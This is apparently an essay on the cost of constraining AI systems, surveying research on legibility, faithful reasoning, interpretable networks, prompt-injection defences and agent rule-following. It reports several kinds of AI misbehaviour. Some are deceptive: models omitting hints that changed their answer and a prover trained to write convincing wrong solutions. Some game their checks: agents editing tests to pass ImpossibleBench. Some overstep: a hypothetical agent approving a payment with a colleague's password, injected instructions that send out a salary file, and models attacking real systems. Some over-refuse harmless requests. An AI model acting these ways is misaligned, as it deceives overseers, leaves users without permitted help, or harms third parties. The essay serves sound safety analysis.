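A language model can at least write out its reasons. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested what happens to those reasons when a developer rewards only correct answers. They used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. With training, the model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and made more mistakes.

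The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Each round had two stages:

1. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so.

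The next verifier learned from the new solutions, including the deceptive ones. Without the sneaky role, the prover could have done well by finding a style that the verifier tended to accept. The aim was a verifier that accepts the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect solution, however cleverly written (soundness).

After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the model's solutions before this training. The prover had also become more accurate, but not as accurate as the model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put it at 20 percentage points, with the prover at 60% accuracy and the model rewarded only for correct answers at 80%.

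The relative size of the two models also mattered. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy stayed high, but the solutions were again hard to follow.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method overstated the tax, because the model had to work out its answer and explain it in the same text. A mathematician who had to solve problems directly in publishable prose would probably solve fewer. Kim and Lee therefore used two models. They trained a version of Llama 2, an old 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, only to get answers right, and then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite each finished solution so that a small verifier could check it.

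| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained both to solve and to convince | 22.3% |

Separation cut the loss from almost 35 points to 0.1. Kim and Lee caution that the single model had no room to think before it wrote its proof, which may explain much of its poor result. If so, some scratch space might have helped as much as a second model. Today's reasoning models think at length before they answer, so they probably lose much less accuracy by writing a clear solution than the models in these experiments did. But they have to write more, and if the working and the clean solution are equally long, the user pays for twice as much text.

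The translator gives reasons that people can check. Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" because it gave the same final answer as the solver in 99.8% of cases, but it could reach that answer by a different route, so Rudin's objection to second models applies here too. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. But a translated reason for refusing a loan could be sound and still hide that the solver relied on the applicant's race. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

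### Reasons that match the decision

Researchers can use a hint to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. They ask the model a question, then ask it again and add that they think the answer is A. If the model switches to A without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, trained two models with 14 billion parameters to reason more faithfully. They cut off each piece of reasoning a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and gave the first part to three other models to finish. The original model earned a reward whenever another model reached the same answer, right or wrong. These are the averages over four reasoning tests for one of the two, Qwen3-14B:

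| Training | Correct answers | Hint acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Faithfulness only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Faithfulness, then correct answers separately | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Training for faithfulness alone lowered accuracy by about three points. Using a single reward for accuracy and faithfulness made the model worse at both than it had been before training. The last method trained the reasoning first, then trained a small set of added weights on the final answers only. This model was more accurate and more faithful than the original.

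However, the version with more faithful reasoning was one point less accurate than the version trained for correct answers alone. For the other model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the loss was about a point and a half. These losses are small, but the benefit is also small, since the best-balanced version of Qwen3-14B still failed to acknowledge the hint almost a third of the time when it changed the answer. The test also checked only for certain words, and a model could learn to mention hints without becoming more open about anything else.

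The reward used by Sivakumaran and colleagues directly measures whether others can follow the reasoning, and the gain in faithfulness is a side effect. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides this into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. For example, "The answer is 5" is perfectly legible but has no coverage, because it gives none of the reasoning that led to the answer.

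Coverage usually takes more text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave increasing portions of each to two small models and recorded how often those models then answered correctly. Three models whose reasoning ranked among the five most helpful, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per problem. Gemma 3 12B, which ranked seventh, wrote 686. A developer who wanted the longer reasoning would have to pay for roughly six times as much text.

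Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 models from different developers and found that the more accurate ones tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking came first for helpfulness and was among the four most accurate, so a model can be good at both. A comparison of models from different developers can't show whether making one model's reasoning more helpful would lower its accuracy.

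DeepSeek made that kind of comparison for one simple aspect of readability, keeping the reasoning in one language. During training, its models tended to mix languages in their reasoning. The company trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping to one language (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). With the reward, the reasoning stayed in one language, and the model did about as well at mathematics but slightly worse at programming.

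### Networks that people can read from the inside

A developer who wants faithful reasons can also build a network whose calculations people can follow, instead of relying on what the model writes. In an ordinary language model, nearly all the weights are in use, and a single neuron may take part in many unrelated calculations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

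The researchers then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the model's performance on that task. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

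The researchers tested their understanding of another circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, by predicting a mistake. The circuit averages a signal over the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers would have been unlikely to predict this from a plausible story made up after the fact.

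Among models of the same total size, those with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits, which made them easier to read, but were worse at predicting code. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to read. But they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, and they conclude that nobody will be able to build a readable frontier model this way.

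When a method needs more computation, a developer with a fixed budget gets a less capable model. At those ratios, $100 million would buy a sparse model only as capable as an ordinary one costing $100,000 to $1 million. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, also lists unstable training and difficulty scaling as the main limits of sparse weights.

Later designs take much less compute to train. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) limit how many features the network can use at once, rather than restricting its weights. They estimate that their model with 1.3 billion parameters took 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. It needed 20 billion tokens of text to predict about as well as the ordinary model did after 3 billion.

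*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a smaller change to existing models. The method removes nearly all the links through which a model draws on earlier words. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of them on average, and its prediction error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The remaining links show which words the model used, but not what it did with them.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report the lowest cost. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and an extra layer of named concepts just before the output. In simplified form, the score of each possible next word is a sum:

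score = contributions of named concepts + contribution of everything else.

For example, the word "liable" might get a score of 5, with 3 coming from the concept of contract law, 1.5 from formal writing and 0.5 from unnamed parts of the calculation. The arithmetic is exact, so these contributions actually produce the score.

The researchers trained models with and without the concept layer across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computation. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant with scale, and the concepts became easier for people to understand as the models grew. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect, because the other models also had more training, so the paired experiments are better evidence.

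Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, goes further and calls the trade-off an artefact of how people design models. He reports that language models built on his theory performed as well as equivalent opaque ones.

Some of these methods explain more than others, which probably accounts for much of the difference in how far they reduce a model's capability. Madsen and colleagues can show that the concept of contract law raised the score of "liable", but the concept layer doesn't show how the rest of the network decided that the text was about contract law. The circuits in OpenAI's sparse models show every step, but only for simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark. Nobody has yet produced a complete, readable account of a difficult decision while keeping the loss of capability small.

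Gao and colleagues suggest a way to get some of this without weakening the main model. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate the internal state of one into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. The main model keeps its accuracy because the sparse model is a separate explainer, like Kim and Lee's translator. Unlike the translator's, its explanations describe the main model's inner workings, and researchers can test them by intervening. The results are preliminary. To limit the expense, the researchers propose covering only a few important behaviours, such as refusal or deception.

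### Obeying a rule and stating it

A forum may also want to know which rules a model follows. An auditor may not be able to find out by asking the model, because training a model to obey a rule doesn't necessarily teach it to state the rule. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training never mentioned a ban. One version learned by imitating recipes in which a program had replaced the five ingredients, for instance butter with olive oil. Another was rewarded for each of the five it left out.

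Agarwal then asked each version about 100 new dishes:

| | Before training | Trained by imitation | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out all five when choosing its own ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it named as ones it avoids, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Named at least one of the five when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The second row probably doesn't show that training destroyed an ability to list the banned ingredients. The model had no ban to report before training, so its score of 0.48 at that point can't have reflected knowledge of a rule. Training did fail to give the model this ability, but the trained model could still describe its own conduct dish by dish. When asked which ingredients it would use, it correctly predicted whether each of the five would appear in its recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess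 based only on how often it avoided each ingredient.

The third row shows a real loss of ability. The model had learned to avoid certain words instead of learning what it should cook, so it could no longer describe what other cooks do. Shapira and colleagues found a similar loss when post-trained models predicted people's choices in games.

Agarwal tried two remedies. The first added 20 examples in which the model states the full list, about 2% of the training data. The naming score stayed at 0.16, and obedience fell from 90% to 78%. The second rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients in its own cooking and for including them when describing a chef's cooking. This restored the lost knowledge, but the model went back to using the ingredients itself and left out all five for only 3% of dishes.

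The study covers one small model, five harmless rules and one wording for each question, and it detects ingredients by matching words. Agarwal warns that safety training at a large company uses very different data on a much larger scale. Still, the results show that an auditor can't assume that a model can list its rules because it behaves well, or that it has no rules because it fails to list them.

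An auditor wouldn't need the model's own account in this case, because a text search could find the five ingredients, much as ordinary software could catch a daily dose of methotrexate. A model trained on many thousands of human preferences may follow rules that nobody listed. Its own account of those rules would be especially useful, but an auditor would have no list to check it against.

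## Keeping an agent within its authority: fixed rules and trained judgment

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft in September 2026, requires the company's own models to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

This matters most for agents, because they act through software tools instead of only giving advice. Suppose an agent has to book a venue by noon, and every payment needs a manager's approval. The manager is on a flight, but the agent can see a colleague's saved password, which would let it approve the payment itself. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent would have to report that it couldn't make the booking. The company would lose the venue, but the manager could still answer for every payment.

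*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the other limits. An agent must stay within the bounds its operator sets and may not expand its goals. Any agents it delegates work to must follow limits at least as strict. Authorised people can correct it or shut it down, and nothing it reads on a web page can change the core rules. A few prohibitions apply whoever is asking. For example, the model may not write code that exploits a security flaw, so a firm with permission to test a client's network would lose that help, much as Fable 5's users did when their requests were blocked. Microsoft plans to revise the draft after a six-week consultation and use it to guide development from 2027, so nobody has yet measured how much it reduces what models can do.

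A filter that checks only the content of an instruction can't enforce most of these limits, because authority depends on who gave the instruction. "Pay this invoice today" is a proper order when it comes from a finance director, but an attack when it appears in the text of the invoice itself.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an order in an email or web page to try to get the model to obey it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that leaves the model as it is and changes what each part of the agent can see.

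Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. Ordinary software runs this program line by line.
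3. When a line requires someone to read the notes, the software passes them to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return the item requested, such as an email address.
4. The software labels every item with its source and with the people who may see it.
5. Before each action, the software compares the labels with policies that people wrote in advance. If the action would break a policy, it blocks the action or asks the user.

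If an attacker adds "delete all files" to the notes, nothing happens. The model that writes the program never sees the line, and the model that sees it can't delete anything. A cleverer attacker might replace Bob's address with another one. The program would then run as planned and try to send the document to a stranger, but the labels show that the stranger has no right to read it, so the software stops before sending. (The researchers call these labels "capabilities", a term from computer security that has nothing to do with what a model is able to do.)

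On AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking, an agent without CaMeL solved 84% of the tasks and one with it solved 77%. The difference is about seven tasks, or one in twelve of those the undefended agent could do. An earlier version of the CaMeL paper reported 67%, so the loss isn't fixed by the design. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and someone has to write its policies.

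The researchers describe the security as provable, which is true of the actions the policies cover. But a false statement in an email can still end up in a summary that the user reads and believes. No policy applies in that case, because no tool has been misused.

CaMeL's design rules out some of the lost tasks. For example, a user may ask an agent to do everything on the to-do list in a colleague's email. CaMeL treats the email as data, so its privileged model can't read it and can't plan the work. Separating instructions from data strictly by source treats the colleague's list the same way as an attacker's instructions, even though the user has authorized the agent to follow the list.

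### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can instead train the model to judge which instructions to follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page.

The training required two kinds of examples. In some, the lower-ranking instruction was compatible with the higher one, and the model learned to follow both. For example, if a developer sets up a model to discuss gardening and a user asks for the answer in Spanish, the model should comply. In others, the two instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. If a web page about roses contains an order to reveal the user's address, the model should keep discussing roses.

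The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. Its resistance to attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions improved by 63%, and it also became more resistant to kinds of attack that were missing from the training. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and language hardly changed, but it sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. This matches what happened when developers trained small models to refuse. Such training can make a model worse at handling harmless requests without lowering its scores on tests of ability.

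A trained ranking lets an agent do things that CaMeL can't, such as reading the colleague's list and carrying it out. But it only makes obedience to an attacker less likely. If an agent obeys a planted order 1% of the time, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 of them succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A small error rate is much less reassuring to someone accountable for a company's payments than it would be on an exam, because attackers can exploit the errors repeatedly.

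### Whether a task done by breaking a rule counts

Ordinary benchmarks check whether an agent reached the goal, but often don't check how. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to show when an agent breaks the rules to pass. They took programming tasks from two well-known benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For instance, the specification might call for a function that returns 5 while the test accepts only 6. A model can therefore pass only by doing something the task didn't allow, such as editing the test or adding a special case that returns the wrong answer.

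GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks, but none of them could be passed honestly, so its score is zero when violations are excluded. On a leaderboard that counts passes, 76% would be an excellent score.

These tasks are artificial, and a result of 76% on them doesn't mean that three-quarters of a model's ordinary passes are dishonest. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) uses business tasks that an agent can complete properly. Alongside the usual completion rate, it reports "completion under policy", which counts a task only if the agent finished it without breaking any rules, such as a requirement to ask for confirmation before deleting a record. For the three agents tested, completion under policy averaged less than two-thirds of the usual completion rate. At that ratio, an agent that completes 30 tasks in 100 would complete fewer than 20 within the rules. Current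 agents complete far more tasks, and their ratio may be different.

Whether the other ten tasks count as capability depends on why someone is asking. A safety evaluator who wants to know what an agent could do if it got out of control should count every success, since even a forbidden one shows what the agent is able to do. A company deciding whether to buy the agent should exclude the forbidden ones, because "book the venue" meant "book it with the manager's approval", and the agent hasn't done that. An agent that loses only forbidden successes is no less useful to the buyer, as with the coding agent that had passed tasks by altering the tests.

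The buyer loses something when a rule also prevents legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from models nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered their scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks, because programmers use tests to find their mistakes. Letting the models read the tests but not change them preserved more of their performance, though it couldn't prevent them from writing special cases into the code to pass the tests. Letting models stop and refer the problem to a person also helped, sharply reducing GPT-5's cheating. Microsoft's rule about failing a task needs this kind of support, and training and testing need to give credit for honest reports of failure, just as they do for "I don't know".

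### The case for judgment

Counting violations assumes that every rule deserves to be followed and applies in every case. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks an agent has to be able to tell when a rule deserves to be followed and when it applies. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. On this view, drawing normative distinctions is a skill, and making a model better at it adds a capability.

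Like Sarma, Lazar argues that no list of rules can cover every situation, and he expects the problem to grow as agents become more general. Someone or something therefore has to interpret the developer's instructions. If people review every decision, they lose most of the benefit of having an agent. A developer could avoid the problem by limiting what agents can do or where they can work, but Lazar objects that this means "leaving a lot of value on the table". He adds that external safeguards also require judgment, because a classifier that blocks requests has to distinguish acceptable ones from unacceptable ones.

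The number of situations alone doesn't establish this, since one rule, such as never paying without approval, covers any number of cases. CaMeL's software enforces such rules without interpreting anything while it runs, because people exercised the judgment when they wrote the policies. Lazar's argument is stronger for rules with exceptions nobody can list, and for vague rules such as "don't disclose anything the client would want to keep private". The colleague's to-do list is a simple example, since the agent has to work out how much authority the user meant to hand over.

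Lazar believes current models are good at the intellectual part of moral judgment. His group generated more than 4,000 short moral cases, kept the best 1,000, and asked models to list the morally relevant facts. It then buried the same cases in irrelevant detail or placed them in the middle of a long chat. The capable models still picked out much the same facts, but a very small model with half a billion parameters failed completely. Lazar accepts that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones.

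Lazar also disputes a less favourable result from a benchmark called MoReBench, in which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas and the best models' analyses earned about 60 to 70% of the marks. The models had not seen the instructions the philosophers followed. When he and a colleague gave models those instructions and had them write criteria of their own, the scores reached 89%, so some of the original gap came from the test's setup. MoReBench still tests written answers to written dilemmas, in which someone has already decided which few hundred words describe the situation.

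### Blind refusal

Training a model to obey rules can make it worse at judging them. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar studied what models do when a user asks for help getting around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience.

The researchers began with real requests from online forums. They then classified the reasons a rule might lack force and the kinds of institution that might impose it, and generated cases for each combination. A rule might lack force because it is unjust or absurd, because it comes from someone with no right to impose it, or because it allows for an exception in the user's case. An invented example is a tenant who asks how to compare rents with the neighbours even though the landlord has forbidden tenants to discuss them. People and automatic checks removed cases in which helping could harm anybody. The study also included control cases,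 where a model would be right to refuse.

The controls are important because a refusal rate alone says little about judgment. Take three imaginary models:

| | Refuses when the rule deserves obedience | Refuses when it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Model B | 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| Model C | 85% | 35% | 50 points |

Model A looks safe and Model B looks helpful, but neither distinguishes between the two kinds of rule. Only Model C does.

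Lazar reports that OpenAI's GPT models behaved like Model A, refusing at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok was like Model B and helped with many plainly harmful requests. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were noticeably better at telling which requests to refuse, though every model refused some requests it should have helped with.

Lazar's explanation is that training a model to obey the rules that apply to it also makes it insist that users obey the rules that apply to them. He blames the training, not a lack of ability. The differences between companies' models are consistent with this, since all the companies make models that can discuss unjust rules intelligently. But the models differ in many other ways, so an experiment that varied only the training would be better evidence.

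If he is right, the tenant loses useful help because of a constraint meant for something else. That reduces delivered capability, and more rules of the same kind would reduce it further. Better judgment would restore some of it without allowing anything harmful.

The result for advice doesn't directly apply to action. A tenant who gets advice still decides whether to defy the landlord, and is responsible for that decision. An agent that ignores a payment rule because it finds the rule absurd has made the decision for the manager. Requiring approval from someone on a plane looks absurd at five to twelve, but an attacker who wants a payment will also try to make the rule look as absurd as possible. An agent can recognise that a rule is bad and still lack the authority to set it aside. It could use its judgment to ask another manager for approval, or to draft an argument for changing the rule.

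### Learning which rules a group enforces

Many of the norms an agent meets at work are arbitrary and unwritten, and general moral reasoning won't reveal them. Wynn and colleagues, whose experiment with the word "brimble" showed that following a norm can raise accuracy, also tested whether models could tell a norm from a habit.

The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms. The newcomer was a model with 4 billion parameters, and the only penalty for breaking a norm was that the other two models replied "No response." No one told the newcomer which norm it had broken. The researchers gave it a separate component that rewrote its messages and, in some versions, ran on a much stronger model. One version copied the style of the group's messages. Another tried to state the norm before rewriting. A third compared messages that had received "No response" with messages that had not, and a fourth kept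 notes on what each member seemed to believe and expect.

All of these helped, but how much they helped depended on the type of norm and the model. In a further test, the established members followed one real norm, which was to include a certain symbol, and had three habits that nobody enforced: including a triangle, the word "side" and the word "velmish". One component produced the rule that every response must contain all four. The better an agent was at following the real norm, the more of the useless habits it copied. Comparing punished messages with unpunished ones reduced the copying but didn't stop it. An explicit penalty for unnecessary imitation didn't stop it either.

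Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues note that children do so because they think the actions are norms, and that they copy less when there is another explanation or when copying has drawbacks. The agents copied almost everything. In an office, this might be harmless, as when an agent keeps sending reports to a manager who retired last year. But if the staff routinely share passwords to save time, an agent that learns from their example will learn to do the same.

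These findings don't necessarily contradict Lazar's confidence, because the two groups tested different abilities. His models read a description and explain which facts matter, while Wynn's agents have to infer a rule that nobody has stated. An employer can avoid much of the second problem by stating the rule. An agent told to "include the symbol" only has to follow an instruction, which models do well. Written rules are limiting when they are meant to cover everything, but they spare an agent much guesswork about the things they do cover.

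### Training the judgment itself

OpenAI has tried to train good judgment directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues defined 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They generated realistic conversations in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria for a good answer.

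In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter for an important visitor arriving in 50 minutes. This requires new software, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. Refusing outright would score badly, and so would updating the whole fleet. In a good answer, the agent looks for a way to avoid the update. If it can't find one, it updates only a few charging robots in the aisles the visitor will see, keeps the old software ready, and tells the director about the remaining risk.

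The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computation, one on ordinary training data and the other on the same data with 5% replaced by these conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the ordinary model scored an average of 0.406 and the other scored 0.607. The second model also did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of behavior such as deception, cheating on tasks and safety, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

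Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. A model that received only health conversations in its 5% did better on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, and cheated less at programming. Models trained on the traits were also harder to push into bad behaviour with prompts or further training on harmful medical answers. The researchers say more work is needed to learn which part of the training caused this.

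The training also made the model better at some of the work users want done. Its scores on two tests of help with mental health rose from 0.385 to 0.479 and from 0.463 to 0.519. It also did substantially better on HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria to grade the quality of an answer as well as its safety. The constraint and the capability overlap here because honesty and care improve an answer to a patient.

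The 53 evaluations don't show whether general ability suffered, because none was chosen to measure it. Any loss would be what the model would have learned from the 5% of ordinary data it didn't get. This is the same kind of hidden loss as in Young's 60° case, where a model improves but could have improved more at something else. The loss is probably small because 95% of the training was unchanged, but measuring it would require testing both models on mathematics and programming.

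### Knowing a norm, acting on it and proving it

Lazar separates analytical competence, which is knowing what the reasons support, from practical competence, which is being disposed to do it. Either can exist without the other. He compares the problem to self-improvement, where people who want to behave better don't usually start with a doctorate in moral philosophy. Most of his group's studies measure analytical competence, and he calls it a bet that this will lead to practical competence.

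The evidence so far gives reasons for caution. Agarwal's recipe model avoided garlic and butter without being able to name them, so it followed a rule it couldn't state. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, models could read the specification but often violated it to pass the test. A model that describes a norm well in an interview may still break it when the norm keeps it from finishing a task, and that is where Fleig-Goldstein would look for a commitment.

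Lazar thinks coherence is what is missing, and his group has tried to measure it. They took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, from weaker to stronger, for example by raising the number of lives saved. Models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times for each pair. A model with settled values should choose the stronger versions at least as often as the weaker ones. On this measure, a base model scored 10% and the best post-trained models between 70 and 80%. Models were less coherent on subjects further from their safety training. If that pattern holds for actions too, an agent's judgment would be least dependable in the unfamiliar situations that fixed rules also don't cover.

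Judgment is also harder to audit. A program can check 10,000 payments in seconds and list those without an approval. If the standard is that the agent should have acted reasonably, someone has to read each case, which takes 833 hours at five minutes per case. Reading a random 1% takes a little over eight hours, but any given bad decision has a 99% chance of being missed. Two auditors may also disagree. Lazar's standard allows any conclusion that is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, which suits a society with many moral views but gives a forum few clear breaches to identify. Courts and medical boards do judge professionals by such standards, but the process is slow and expensive.

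Suppose a user tells an agent to do everything on the list in a colleague's email. The colleague listed two tasks, booking a room and paying a caterer £400. An attacker who got into the colleague's account added a third, sending the staff salary file to a new accountant.

| Design | Room and caterer | Salary file |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions kept apart from data, as in CaMeL | Not done, unless the user copies the list into the request | Not sent |
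| Trained ranking of instructions | Done | Possibly sent, because the user authorised the list |
| Trained judgment | Done | Probably not sent before the agent asks, but without any guarantee |
| Trained judgment, plus software that releases staff records only with approval | Done | Not sent without approval |

The last design adds one phone call for the user, which would be a nuisance when the new accountant is genuine. Like the ban on daily methotrexate, it covers only what somebody thought to list, so if the attacker asks for the customer database instead, the agent's judgment may be the only safeguard.

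## Whether the cost is worth paying, and who pays it

A phone call before an agent sends out the staff salary file is plainly worth making. Most constraints are harder to judge because the harm they prevent is uncertain, while users notice every day what they lose. The argument for accepting that loss has four premises.

1. Without the constraint, the model might do serious harm or help somebody else do it.
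2. The constraint makes that harm less likely.
3. The expected harm it prevents is greater than the benefit users lose.
4. No cheaper measure would prevent as much.

Therefore, the developer should adopt the constraint.

There is already some evidence for premise 1. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The harm therefore isn't only hypothetical, though the 21% rate doesn't indicate how often an agent would misbehave in an office, because a hacking exercise invites this kind of behaviour.

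Premise 2 depends on what other safeguards are in place. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, that chance is one in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. So a developer can't tell how much protection a safeguard adds by testing it on its own.

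Premise 3 can be written as a rule. Let p₀ be the chance of the harm without the constraint, p₁ the chance with it, H the size of the harm and B the benefit lost. The constraint is worth its cost if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > B.

In an invented example, an agent that handles payroll for an accountancy firm's clients has a 2% chance each year of leaking their records, which would cost £4 million. If a manager has to approve every transfer of records, the chance falls to 0.5%, but the staff time and delays cost £30,000 a year. The approvals prevent an expected loss of 0.015 × £4 million = £60,000 a year, so they are worth having. They would only break even if a leak cost £2 million, or if they cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points.

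Premise 4 still has to be checked. Suppose the manager approves only transfers to addresses outside the firm. This costs £5,000 a year and lowers the chance of a leak to 0.8%, which prevents an expected loss of £48,000. The firm is £43,000 better off, compared with £30,000 under the broader rule. Extending approval to internal transfers would prevent another £12,000 of expected loss but cost another £25,000. So a constraint can pass the test as a whole even though much of it is wasteful. A developer who defends a very wide safety margin by pointing to the harm it prevents has not yet shown that the margin needs to be so wide.

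### Where the rule strains

The example gave the firm its probabilities, but nobody knows the probabilities of the most serious harms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

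Suppose a disaster would cause $300 billion in damage and a safeguard against it costs $3 billion a year. The safeguard breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by one percentage point. An expert who thinks it cuts the chance by 5 points values it at $15 billion a year, and one who thinks it cuts the chance by 0.05 points values it at $150 million. Calculating the break-even point shows that the experts disagree about how much the safeguard reduces the risk, but it can't resolve that disagreement, and there are no past cases that could.

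Irreversible harm raises a different difficulty, because a developer can often learn more by waiting to decide. Suppose a new model is worth £10 million if it is sound, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. A year of testing would reveal any flaw, and the delay would cost £3 million.

| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw does £200 million of damage before anyone can stop it | −£11 million | £6 million |
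| The company notices the flaw and withdraws the model after £5 million of damage | £8.5 million | £6 million |

The better decision can differ even when the chance of a flaw is the same. A company that can take a model back may do better to release it and watch it closely, but it should test the model first if the first mistake could be irreversible.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. When a constraint slows medical research, some of the loss is people's lives, which a better model next year can't restore.

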